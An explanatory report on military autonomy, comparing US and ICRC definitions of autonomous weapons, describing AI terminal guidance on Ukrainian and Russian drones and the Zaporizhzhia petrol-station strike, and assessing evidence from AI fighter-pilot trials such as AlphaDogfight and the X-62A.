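# Military autonomy at or near human level: operator roles, force multiplication and human control

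## What makes a military system autonomous

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, vehicle or piece of software to carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. A drone (an aircraft with no crew aboard) that finds its own way home has a little autonomy, and a ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and fires while the crew watches has much more. Armed forces have owned such machines for decades, and governments have debated at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years whether weapons that pick their own targets need special rules. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing because machines might now take over more jobs from trained people, including flying, searching, planning an attack and, in some cases, choosing what to strike.

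Engineers often distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine responds to a fixed trigger in a fixed way, as a thermostat or a landmine does. An autonomous machine has a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. It senses its surroundings, compares possible actions and picks one, as a drone does when it plans a new route around a storm. The boundary is blurred, because enough fixed rules combined produce behaviour that looks like choice. The most widely shared definition of autonomous weapons does not use this distinction. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls that definition the "standard view" and notes that it covers purely mechanical devices, including landmines, as well as the most sophisticated AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a US defence official who expected some future autonomous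 weapons to have no AI.

Autonomy also describes individual functions better than whole platforms. An armed drone has to navigate, find objects, select one as a target and fire, and its designers can assign each of these jobs to a person or to the machine. A cruise missile that flies itself to a building an officer chose has a great deal of autonomy in navigation and none in selection. A landmine does not navigate, but it "selects" whoever steps on it. For this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, sets navigation aside. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) classes a weapon as autonomous only if it has autonomy in selecting targets and applying force to them. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, likewise treats autonomy as a spectrum across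 functions and reports no accepted test for calling a weapon "fully" autonomous.

### The official definitions

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, gives the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The operator is the person who runs the weapon or the platform that carries it, and to engage a target is to use force against it. In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, the operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Public argument often misses that a supervised weapon of this kind is still autonomous.

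A semi-autonomous weapon system, under the same directive, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can track and identify possible targets, rank the ones that the operator selected, time the shot and home in on its own, but it may not choose the target. A "specific target group" means a discrete collection, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank.

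The ICRC definition is close to the American one but describes the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect something in the environment, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes if this matches a general "target profile". As a result, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

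Some governments and scholars have wanted a stricter definition. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the Ministry of Defence state that it owned no fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing any. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition prejudges whether autonomous weapons are lawful, because nobody could properly test a weapon that rewrites itself in the field, and the law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control. They also object to the standard definition because, read literally, it could include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They propose keeping the standard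 wording as a base, restricting it to machines, and adding further terms for each purpose. That seems sensible for an introduction too, so this report uses "autonomous weapon system" in the broad American sense from here on.

### Machines that selected targets before modern AI

In the broad sense, autonomous weapons are decades old. Since about 1980, US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, designed to destroy missiles in the last seconds before they hit the ship. In automatic mode, the gun searches for targets, identifies which radar tracks are threats, aims and fires without anyone approving the shot. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers since the 1980s, links a powerful radar to the ship's missiles, and the crew can choose how much to delegate to it. In its most automatic setting, it fires at whatever meets criteria the crew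 entered beforehand.

Phalanx and Aegis defend the ship that carries them, while the Harpy searches for targets to attack. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. From the early 1990s the Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing the specific radar. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon thirty years ago.

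These machines have little ability to interpret what they detect, so they depend heavily on the circumstances in which they are used. Few other things resemble a missile closing on a ship at great speed, and an air-defence radar can be detected by its transmissions. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. American policy reflects this history. It requires senior review of most autonomous weapons but exempts operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects.

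### In, on and out of the loop

Outside government, people more often describe a weapon by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine applies force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own, but a person can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and strikes targets without human input.

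These phrases are useful, but they are not legal categories. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which analyzes the directive's 2012 version, points out that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 glossary does not use it either. Specialists also disagree on how the two vocabularies correspond. Just Security pairs "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, while *Warfare* (2026) uses "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. *Warfare* also classes the Phalanx as out of the loop, because the gun acts so much faster than a sailor can monitor it and react. The ICRC describes guns of this kind as human-supervised, which most people would call on the loop. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether an operator's formal ability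 to stop the gun counts as supervision when there are only seconds to use it.

States have partly agreed on a common description of the weapons themselves. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that a UN group of governmental experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Lundgren and Wood quote its wording, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. They think this wording is also loose, because debris from a missile interceptor can kill people on the ground. In November states gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument, but News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN wording is therefore a characterisation for further talks,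 and no treaty obliges any state to use it.

### Software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. American forces use one such system, Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting. The ICRC excludes these tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, and the American directive applies only to weapon systems.

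Bondar and Mande, analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, want to move that line. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive, and in *Defining Autonomy* they argue that the new text should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. They reason that the decision to kill is shifting from the individual drone to the program that directs many drones. This proposal is hard to fault, because a program that assigns a target to a missile and launches it with no person involved already does, together with the missile, what the directive describes. But they also want the directive to cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader. That would include a program that only suggests targets to an officer who then decides, which is the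 kind of program the term "decision support" is meant to describe.

### One small drone, four ways

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to a single machine, here a small quadcopter with a camera, an explosive charge and a computer that can recognise vehicles in the video. The hardware stays the same throughout, and only the division of labour between the operator and the machine changes.

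| Set-up | US Department of Defense | ICRC | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator flies it into the target by hand | Outside the directive | Not autonomous | In |
| It holds a lock on a vehicle that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | In, up to the moment of release |
| It chooses a vehicle inside a box that the operator drew | Usually autonomous | Autonomous, with one doubtful case | On if the operator can stop it, otherwise out |
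| It searches freely | Autonomous | Autonomous | On if the operator can stop it, otherwise out |

The drone is easy to classify when an operator flies it by hand, because the US directive excludes manually guided munitions. Software that only steadies the drone in the wind does not change this classification.

With the lock, the operator marks a tank on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Just Security, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, worked roughly like this: operators picked the final targets, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. If smoke hides the tank and the tracker latches on to a truck beside it, the drone hits something nobody chose. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous, because the American definition depends on what the weapon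 is intended to do, and the strike on the truck falls under a separate heading, "unintended engagement". The term "in the loop" is harder to apply, because the operator was in the loop when marking the tank but had no part in what followed.

Classification becomes uncertain when the operator assigns the drone an area to attack. If the operator draws a square on the map and tells the drone to attack any tank inside it, the drone is autonomous under both the Pentagon and ICRC definitions, since "any tank" is a type of target. If the operator draws the same square around a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft has just spotted, the formation is a specific target group, and the same drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because the operator knows what is in the square. The ICRC definition is harder to apply to this second case. It exempts locking on to "pre-defined" targets,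 and a known formation might count as one, but a general profile still triggers the strike and the user does not pick the individual tank.

This problem gets worse as a sighting ages. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm against a tank formation sighted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, because it sets no limit on how old a sighting may be or how far a group may spread before it stops being the group that the operator selected.

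In the free search, the operator launches the drone with an instruction to attack armoured vehicles wherever it finds them. The drone is autonomous under both definitions. Still, it acts "freely" only within the limits set by its battery and the target profile that the programmers wrote. Having no box differs only in degree from having a very large one, and neither definition sets a threshold in square kilometres.

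In real cases, it is hard to tell from the strike alone how autonomous a drone was, because a drone in the second set-up and one in the fourth may hit the same tank in the same way. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones, without a data link to an operator, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. Just Security's account of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, relies on Ukrainian intelligence and on reports that the munition can perceive, select and engage targets unaided. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest, but in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

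Whether a drone that offers all four set-ups in a menu counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Anduril's Altius drone could carry out a whole mission alone, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security infers that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in the choice to let it act. That describes practice accurately, but the US Department of Defense's written definition is stricter and counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Under that definition, the quadcopter with the menu is an autonomous weapon system even when its operator flies it by hand.

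### The law of war, and the claim to test

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs every attack, regardless of how the system is labeled. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

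All of this calls for judgement about a particular situation, and autonomy changes the point at which people exercise it. A pilot can look at the target and decide, whereas the ICRC reads the law as requiring the user of an autonomous weapon to assess, at the moment of activation, every strike the weapon might make. This is manageable for a Phalanx on the open sea but much harder for a drone over a town, where a pick-up truck may carry fighters or a family, unless the drone can tell the difference about as well as a soldier could.

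A common argument about the future of war makes two claims. The first is that armed forces can hand over more of the fighting only if AI performs at or near the level of a trained person. The second is that once it does, people will supervise and command many machines instead of controlling one each. CSIS confidently predicts a version of the second claim, in which humans withdraw first to remote-control stations and later to a place on the loop. The Phalanx and the Harpy disprove the strongest form of the first claim, because they took over target selection with nothing resembling human intelligence. It is still unclear whether, without near-human AI, autonomy can spread beyond missile and radar targets to the cluttered places where most fighting happens, and whether the people in charge of such machines would command more of them.

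## Why armed forces are giving machines more to do

Armed forces have pressing reasons to give machines more work, even where the machines perform worse than trained people. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link between a pilot and a drone, and some engagements end before a person can react. Trained crews are scarce, while factories now produce cheap drones by the million. Each of these pressures leads armed forces to give machines somewhat different jobs, and the war in Ukraine shows most clearly which ones.

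Pilots on the ground steer most drones in the war in Ukraine by remote control, so a drone can be unmanned without being autonomous. Public accounts often blur this distinction. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces carried out the first fully unmanned operation of the war, attacking Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered these machines from a distance.

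### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting strong noise on the drone's frequencies. Russian units have large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Even without a jammer, a hill or building can block the signal as the drone descends, so the link tends to fail in the final seconds of the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

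Ukrainian engineers have responded with a technique called last-mile or terminal guidance, which lets pilots finish their work before that point. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies to the target area by hand while watching the signal-to-noise reading. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through the jammed zone. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on, after which the onboard computer can fly the drone into the target alone.

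A rival module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, divides the last step between several programs. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target through the video, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. 24 Канал's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* reports that the operator can still move the aim point while the link is working.

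The TFL-1 takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres, and its makers now claim that a newer drone can lock on from a kilometre away. Both distances are greater than the range of a portable jammer, so the drone no longer needs its link by the time the jammer can cut it. This guidance helps much less against jamming that covers the whole target area, because the pilot needs working video to find the target. The pilot still selects the target, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition.

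### What the guidance adds

Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones have a 10 to 15 percent success rate, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. In the study's main comparison, the success rate is 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct for a pilot who starts at 20 percent. A pilot who starts at 10 percent would improve seven- to eightfold, and a highly skilled one less than threefold. Some interviewees sell these systems, so the upper figures need support from other sources.

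Reports from individual units are less consistent. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays reporting by Le Monde, one unit hit the chosen target with each of the first ten drones it launched with the TFL-1. A pilot in the 412th Nemesis brigade counted about half of 20 launches as successes. The module's makers claim that it makes combat missions two to four times as effective, but 24 Канал notes that they give no details of how they tested this.

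Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, ran a more controlled trial in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies did, РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports. The trial is good evidence that the technique works, but passing it doesn't show that a module is reliable, because one that hits only half the time would pass half the time.

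Much of the spread between these figures probably comes from what each source counts. A combat mission can fail because the pilot never finds a target, or because jamming brings the drone down long before it locks on, and guidance over the last few hundred metres fixes neither problem. A hit rate of 70 or 80 percent is easy to believe for drones that have already locked on, but it looks optimistic for whole missions. A hit also does not always knock out the target. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means it strikes the tank but not necessarily a weak point in the armour.

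Armed forces can also counter jamming without autonomy, by having a pilot steer through a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it. The cable gives off no radio signal to jam. Such drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). At least one large user has therefore mostly answered jamming by giving the human pilot a better link, though 24 Канал describes manufacturers moving from cables towards AI modules.

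### Targets too fast for a remote pilot

FPV pilots also work with outdated information. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres. If the truck is driving towards the drone, the pilot has even less time to correct the course. Even without jamming, the delay may make onboard guidance necessary to hit a fast vehicle. As with jamming, the machine would take over the steering after a person has chosen the target.

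Air defence adds to this pressure. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that Russia's newer Geran-4 attack drone has a jet engine and uses its speed and altitude to evade the low-cost interceptors on which Ukraine depends. These interceptors are also drones, and more of them now steer themselves to the target after an operator has locked them on to it.

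In the last stage of The Fourth Law's development plan, small sentry drones would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky through cameras and launch themselves at any enemy FPV drone that appears. The company would let the drones select and engage targets as well as steer themselves, for the same reason that the US Navy lets the Phalanx gun fire without approval. This is harder to do over a trench than on the open sea, because the sky over a Ukrainian trench is full of Ukrainian drones that look much like Russian ones.

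### Too few trained crews

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat. Russia has many more people to draw on, and soldiers get tired, frightened and cold. Drone pilots are especially hard to replace because flying an FPV drone takes long practice, and they have become prime targets as drones have come to dominate the battlefield.

Autonomous functions greatly shorten drone pilots' training. A soldier can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying the whole attack by hand requires many flight hours. This eases a shortage of skill more than a shortage of people, because someone still has to fly each drone to the target area and lock it onto the target. An army with twice as many drones in the air at once therefore still needs about twice as many pilots, though they can be less experienced.

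Software replaces more human labour in watching and listening. Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, takes in tens of terabytes of data a day, far more than analysts could view. AI tools rank live drone videos by how much is happening in them so that staff don't spend their shifts watching empty fields, but people still do most of the classifying and logging. The Zvook network detects drones and missiles using microphone stations that cost about $500 each. It usually puts a detection on the map within 12 seconds and has a false alarm rate of 1.6 percent. Griselda transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder estimates that it removes 99 percent of the human labour in that one narrow task. All of these are decision-support tools, not autonomous weapons.

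### Cheap drones in large numbers

Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPV drones. Mass production like this works only if each drone is cheap enough to lose. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a drone in the $500 class that uses AI guidance for the final approach and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, cheap enough to lose with the drone. Developers keep the cost down by training small models on small sets of images and running them on inexpensive chips.

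Attacking with many drones at once requires a different kind of autonomy. If every drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits how many can attack together. To exceed that limit, the drones have to navigate on their own and divide the targets among themselves. In a swarm, they do this by communicating and adapting to each other. At the end of 2024, Ukrainian swarms existed only as small experiments, so the demand for more drones had mostly been met with piloted ones.

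Price also limits autonomy. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde, according to Інше ТВ, that the TFL-1 would need more powerful cameras to recognise people reliably. The cheap drones that armies most want to release in large numbers therefore have the weakest cameras, yet a drone that picks its own targets depends on its camera far more than one that follows a truck an operator has marked.

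### How much people still fly

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the number built that year. Use has grown since. About 20 brigades had the TFL-1 by November 2025, and Ukraine's defense ministry says AI-enabled drone strikes rose tenfold in 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). Without the number of strikes in January, the share of all strikes that had AI guidance by September can't be calculated from that increase, and it could still be small.

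Most of these "AI" strikes also involve very little autonomy. Until the experiments of 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine's long-range drones also use computers to navigate, comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data and following routes of more than a thousand waypoints around Russian air defences. Even so, the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies only part of its route on its own, and operators guide most of its final approach by hand. People therefore still fly, or at least aim, the great majority of both sides' drones.

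The exceptions are tests, and mostly only the side that ran them has described them. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that about two years earlier ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians.

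### The strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced drone that resembles a model aeroplane, crashed near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer reported in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software had guided the drone, with no pilot involved. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

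Investigators had examined debris from this attack and from others in the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the modules was not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which relays the same investigation, reports that, according to Ukrainian officials and an air-defence crew on duty that day, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

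From this the investigators inferred that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once it was close, the software would choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

The missing antenna proves little, because a drone that follows a preset route does not need one. The Nvidia chip is also weak evidence, although Antena 3 reports the argument that a drone on a preset route would not need one. The module also matched terrain images to keep the drone on course, which takes a computer whether or not the drone selects targets. The German-made Vector, a reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian service that attacks nothing, carries the same Nvidia computer. The list of target types in the code is much better evidence, but the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials and experts for it. Nvidia confirmed what hardware was in the photographs,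 but not what the software did.

The published accounts also leave some doubt about which drones the evidence came from. Reporters photographed modules from two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the modules were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators also recovered some from this attack.

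It has not been established that the software selected a target that day. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Because it never reached the tanks, nobody can tell from the impact whether it had already picked one. The three deaths are better evidence of bad navigation than of a machine deciding to kill these people. Human planners chose the petrol station. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, and the reason for this choice of targets is unclear.

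Even if the Ukrainian reconstruction is entirely correct, the drone is hard to classify. If an operator selected the station as the individual target, the software only chose where on it to strike, and the American directive could treat the drone as semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised in the neighbourhood, it meets both the American and the ICRC definitions of an autonomous weapon. The city's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

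### Russian and Chinese programmes

Ukrainian investigators report the same Nvidia module in Russia's Molniya, V2U loitering munition, MS001 (an upgraded Shahed attack drone) and S-71M cruise missile. A Ukrainian general wrote in 2025, according to TechSpot, that the MS001 could see, analyse, decide and strike without outside commands. This is an enemy officer's account of a weapon then in field tests, and the module's presence does not show which decisions Russia lets a weapon make.

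Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, believes that Russia used the V2U drone to train its neural network, then moved the same camera and computer setup to the much more common Molniya. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he thinks both sides are in the early stages of testing drones that select their own targets in combat. Some of the V2U trials covered only guidance over the last stretch of flight. Russia seems to be extending autonomy one function at a time, much as Ukrainian companies are.

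China's programmes are harder to judge, because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines, but it did not show how much of their work remote pilots do. China's influence on the war in Ukraine is easier to document. Its ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine helped push Ukrainian manufacturers towards making their own. The Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone is mounted on a Chinese circuit board, and according to Ukrainian authorities, about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

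### The American shift

The United States has drawn lessons from the war in Ukraine and is requesting money to act on them. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included a separate line for autonomy for the first time, at $13.4 billion. The largest part, $9.4 billion, was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft, so the total mixes autonomous machines with ones that people fly remotely. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for one organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly all of it through a special spending bill outside the regular annual budget. Congress decides how much of these requests the Pentagon can spend.

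The department's record so far is a reason for caution. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Replicator had delivered hundreds by the deadline, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work.

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a larger reorganisation that would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command would have some of the powers of a separate military service and would link drone purchasing to combat use. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the success of any one type of drone. He also announced new military career fields for robotics.

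The command does not exist yet, and a temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the team's memo of 30 November, which sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Creating a command of this kind requires a law from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate his existing powers, which would presumably produce something weaker than what he announced. Under the memo, the command is meant to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building cheap "unmanned capabilities" in quantity, a description that also fits ordinary FPV drones flown by pilots.

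## What human-level performance means and where machines have reached it

Claims that AI performs at "human level" usually rest on a test of one task under fixed conditions. Armed forces need to know more before they rely on a machine, especially how well it performs when conditions change and how often it makes grave mistakes. A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A weapon can also be autonomous without performing at human level, as the Phalanx gun is.

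### Four meanings of "human level"

The lowest standard for human-level performance is matching, on a fixed task, the average person who does the job. Testers might show a program and a group of soldiers the same hundred photographs and count how many vehicles each identifies correctly. A harder standard is matching an expert on the same task. Ukraine's most skilled FPV drone pilots succeed about three times as often as typical ones, so a machine that succeeded twice as often as a typical pilot would still fall short of the best.

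Neither standard covers performance when conditions change. A machine matches people across changing conditions if its performance falls no further than theirs when the weather, terrain, equipment or enemy's behaviour differs from what it trained on. A soldier who learned to recognise tanks in summer can usually still recognise one under snow, but a program trained on summer images may not. To measure this, testers have to vary the conditions and test people under the same ones.

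The most demanding sense of human-level performance is matching people's reliability in rare cases, such as an ambulance parked among army trucks or a soldier trying to surrender. Average scores hide failures in these cases. If ambulances make up half a percent of the vehicles in a test, a program can misidentify every one and still score 99.5 percent.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a machine completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. A hundred failure-free trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 3 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to show that a machine fails less than once in a thousand attempts. The best-known tests of AI pilots have involved a few dozen flights or races at most.

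### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The most famous victory of a machine over a military expert took place in a simulator in August 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had invited eight teams to build AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range battle between two aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. The best of these opponents was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns from rewards and penalties which ones to favour. This opponent trained against earlier copies of itself, without human input.

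An agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the contest between machines and then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger". Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes. Banger lasted longer in the final fight by manoeuvring sharply but, according to the Center for Public Integrity, did not fire a shot in any of the five.

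One of the machine's important advantages was what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", meaning exact, constant data on its opponent's position and movement. The organisers designed Banger's display to provide matching information, but Banger had to read it, while the agent received the numbers directly. In a real fight, neither side would have such complete data. A pilot has to find the other aircraft by eye or with sensors, and can lose sight of it.

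The agent also won largely through very accurate gun attacks from the front. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent's developers had not yet trained it to follow pilots' safety rules. Human pilots practise under these rules, so Banger was probably less prepared for an opponent that ignored them.

The trial shows that a machine could beat an expert at this game. Its organisers conclude more broadly that AI agents could "surpass the performance of human experts", but one pilot and five fights are weak evidence for that. If the fights were independent, a machine that beat Banger only 55 percent of the time would still win all five about one time in twenty. How the machine won suggests a bigger gap than 55 percent would imply, but another expert with more practice against it might have done better. The programme manager, quoted in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of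 Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), was more careful and said that the AI had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment".

### AI in the cockpit of a real fighter

DARPA then moved its agents to the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it with pilots aboard. The first flights, in December 2022, produced no major problems, though DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulated results. Over 21 test flights up to September 2023, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the X-62A's flight-critical software.

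That month, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The testers started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents. According to Defense News (2024), they never had to take over.

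These flights answered an objection to the simulator trial, because the agents had to control a real aircraft close to another one. They did not establish how well the agents fight. The officers in charge said that the X-62A had performed well, but The Washington Times reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. Even 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible with a takeover rate of about 13 percent per flight. The evidence for any single version is weaker still, because the software kept changing and the testers switched between agents, so no version flew all 21.

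DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, reports that the combat flights continued in 2024. The newest results come from tests with a live sensor. In April 2026 the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft, and an AI agent used the sensor's data to fly towards a T-38 training jet and into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights moved the testing beyond simulated target data.

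This is an advance on AlphaDogfight, where the simulator gave the agent complete information about its opponent. But an intercept is much easier than a dogfight, because it ends when the aircraft reaches a good position. The company, which makes both the sensor and the AI agents, does not report how many attempts failed or how a human pilot did on the same intercepts. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) gives the same totals. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.

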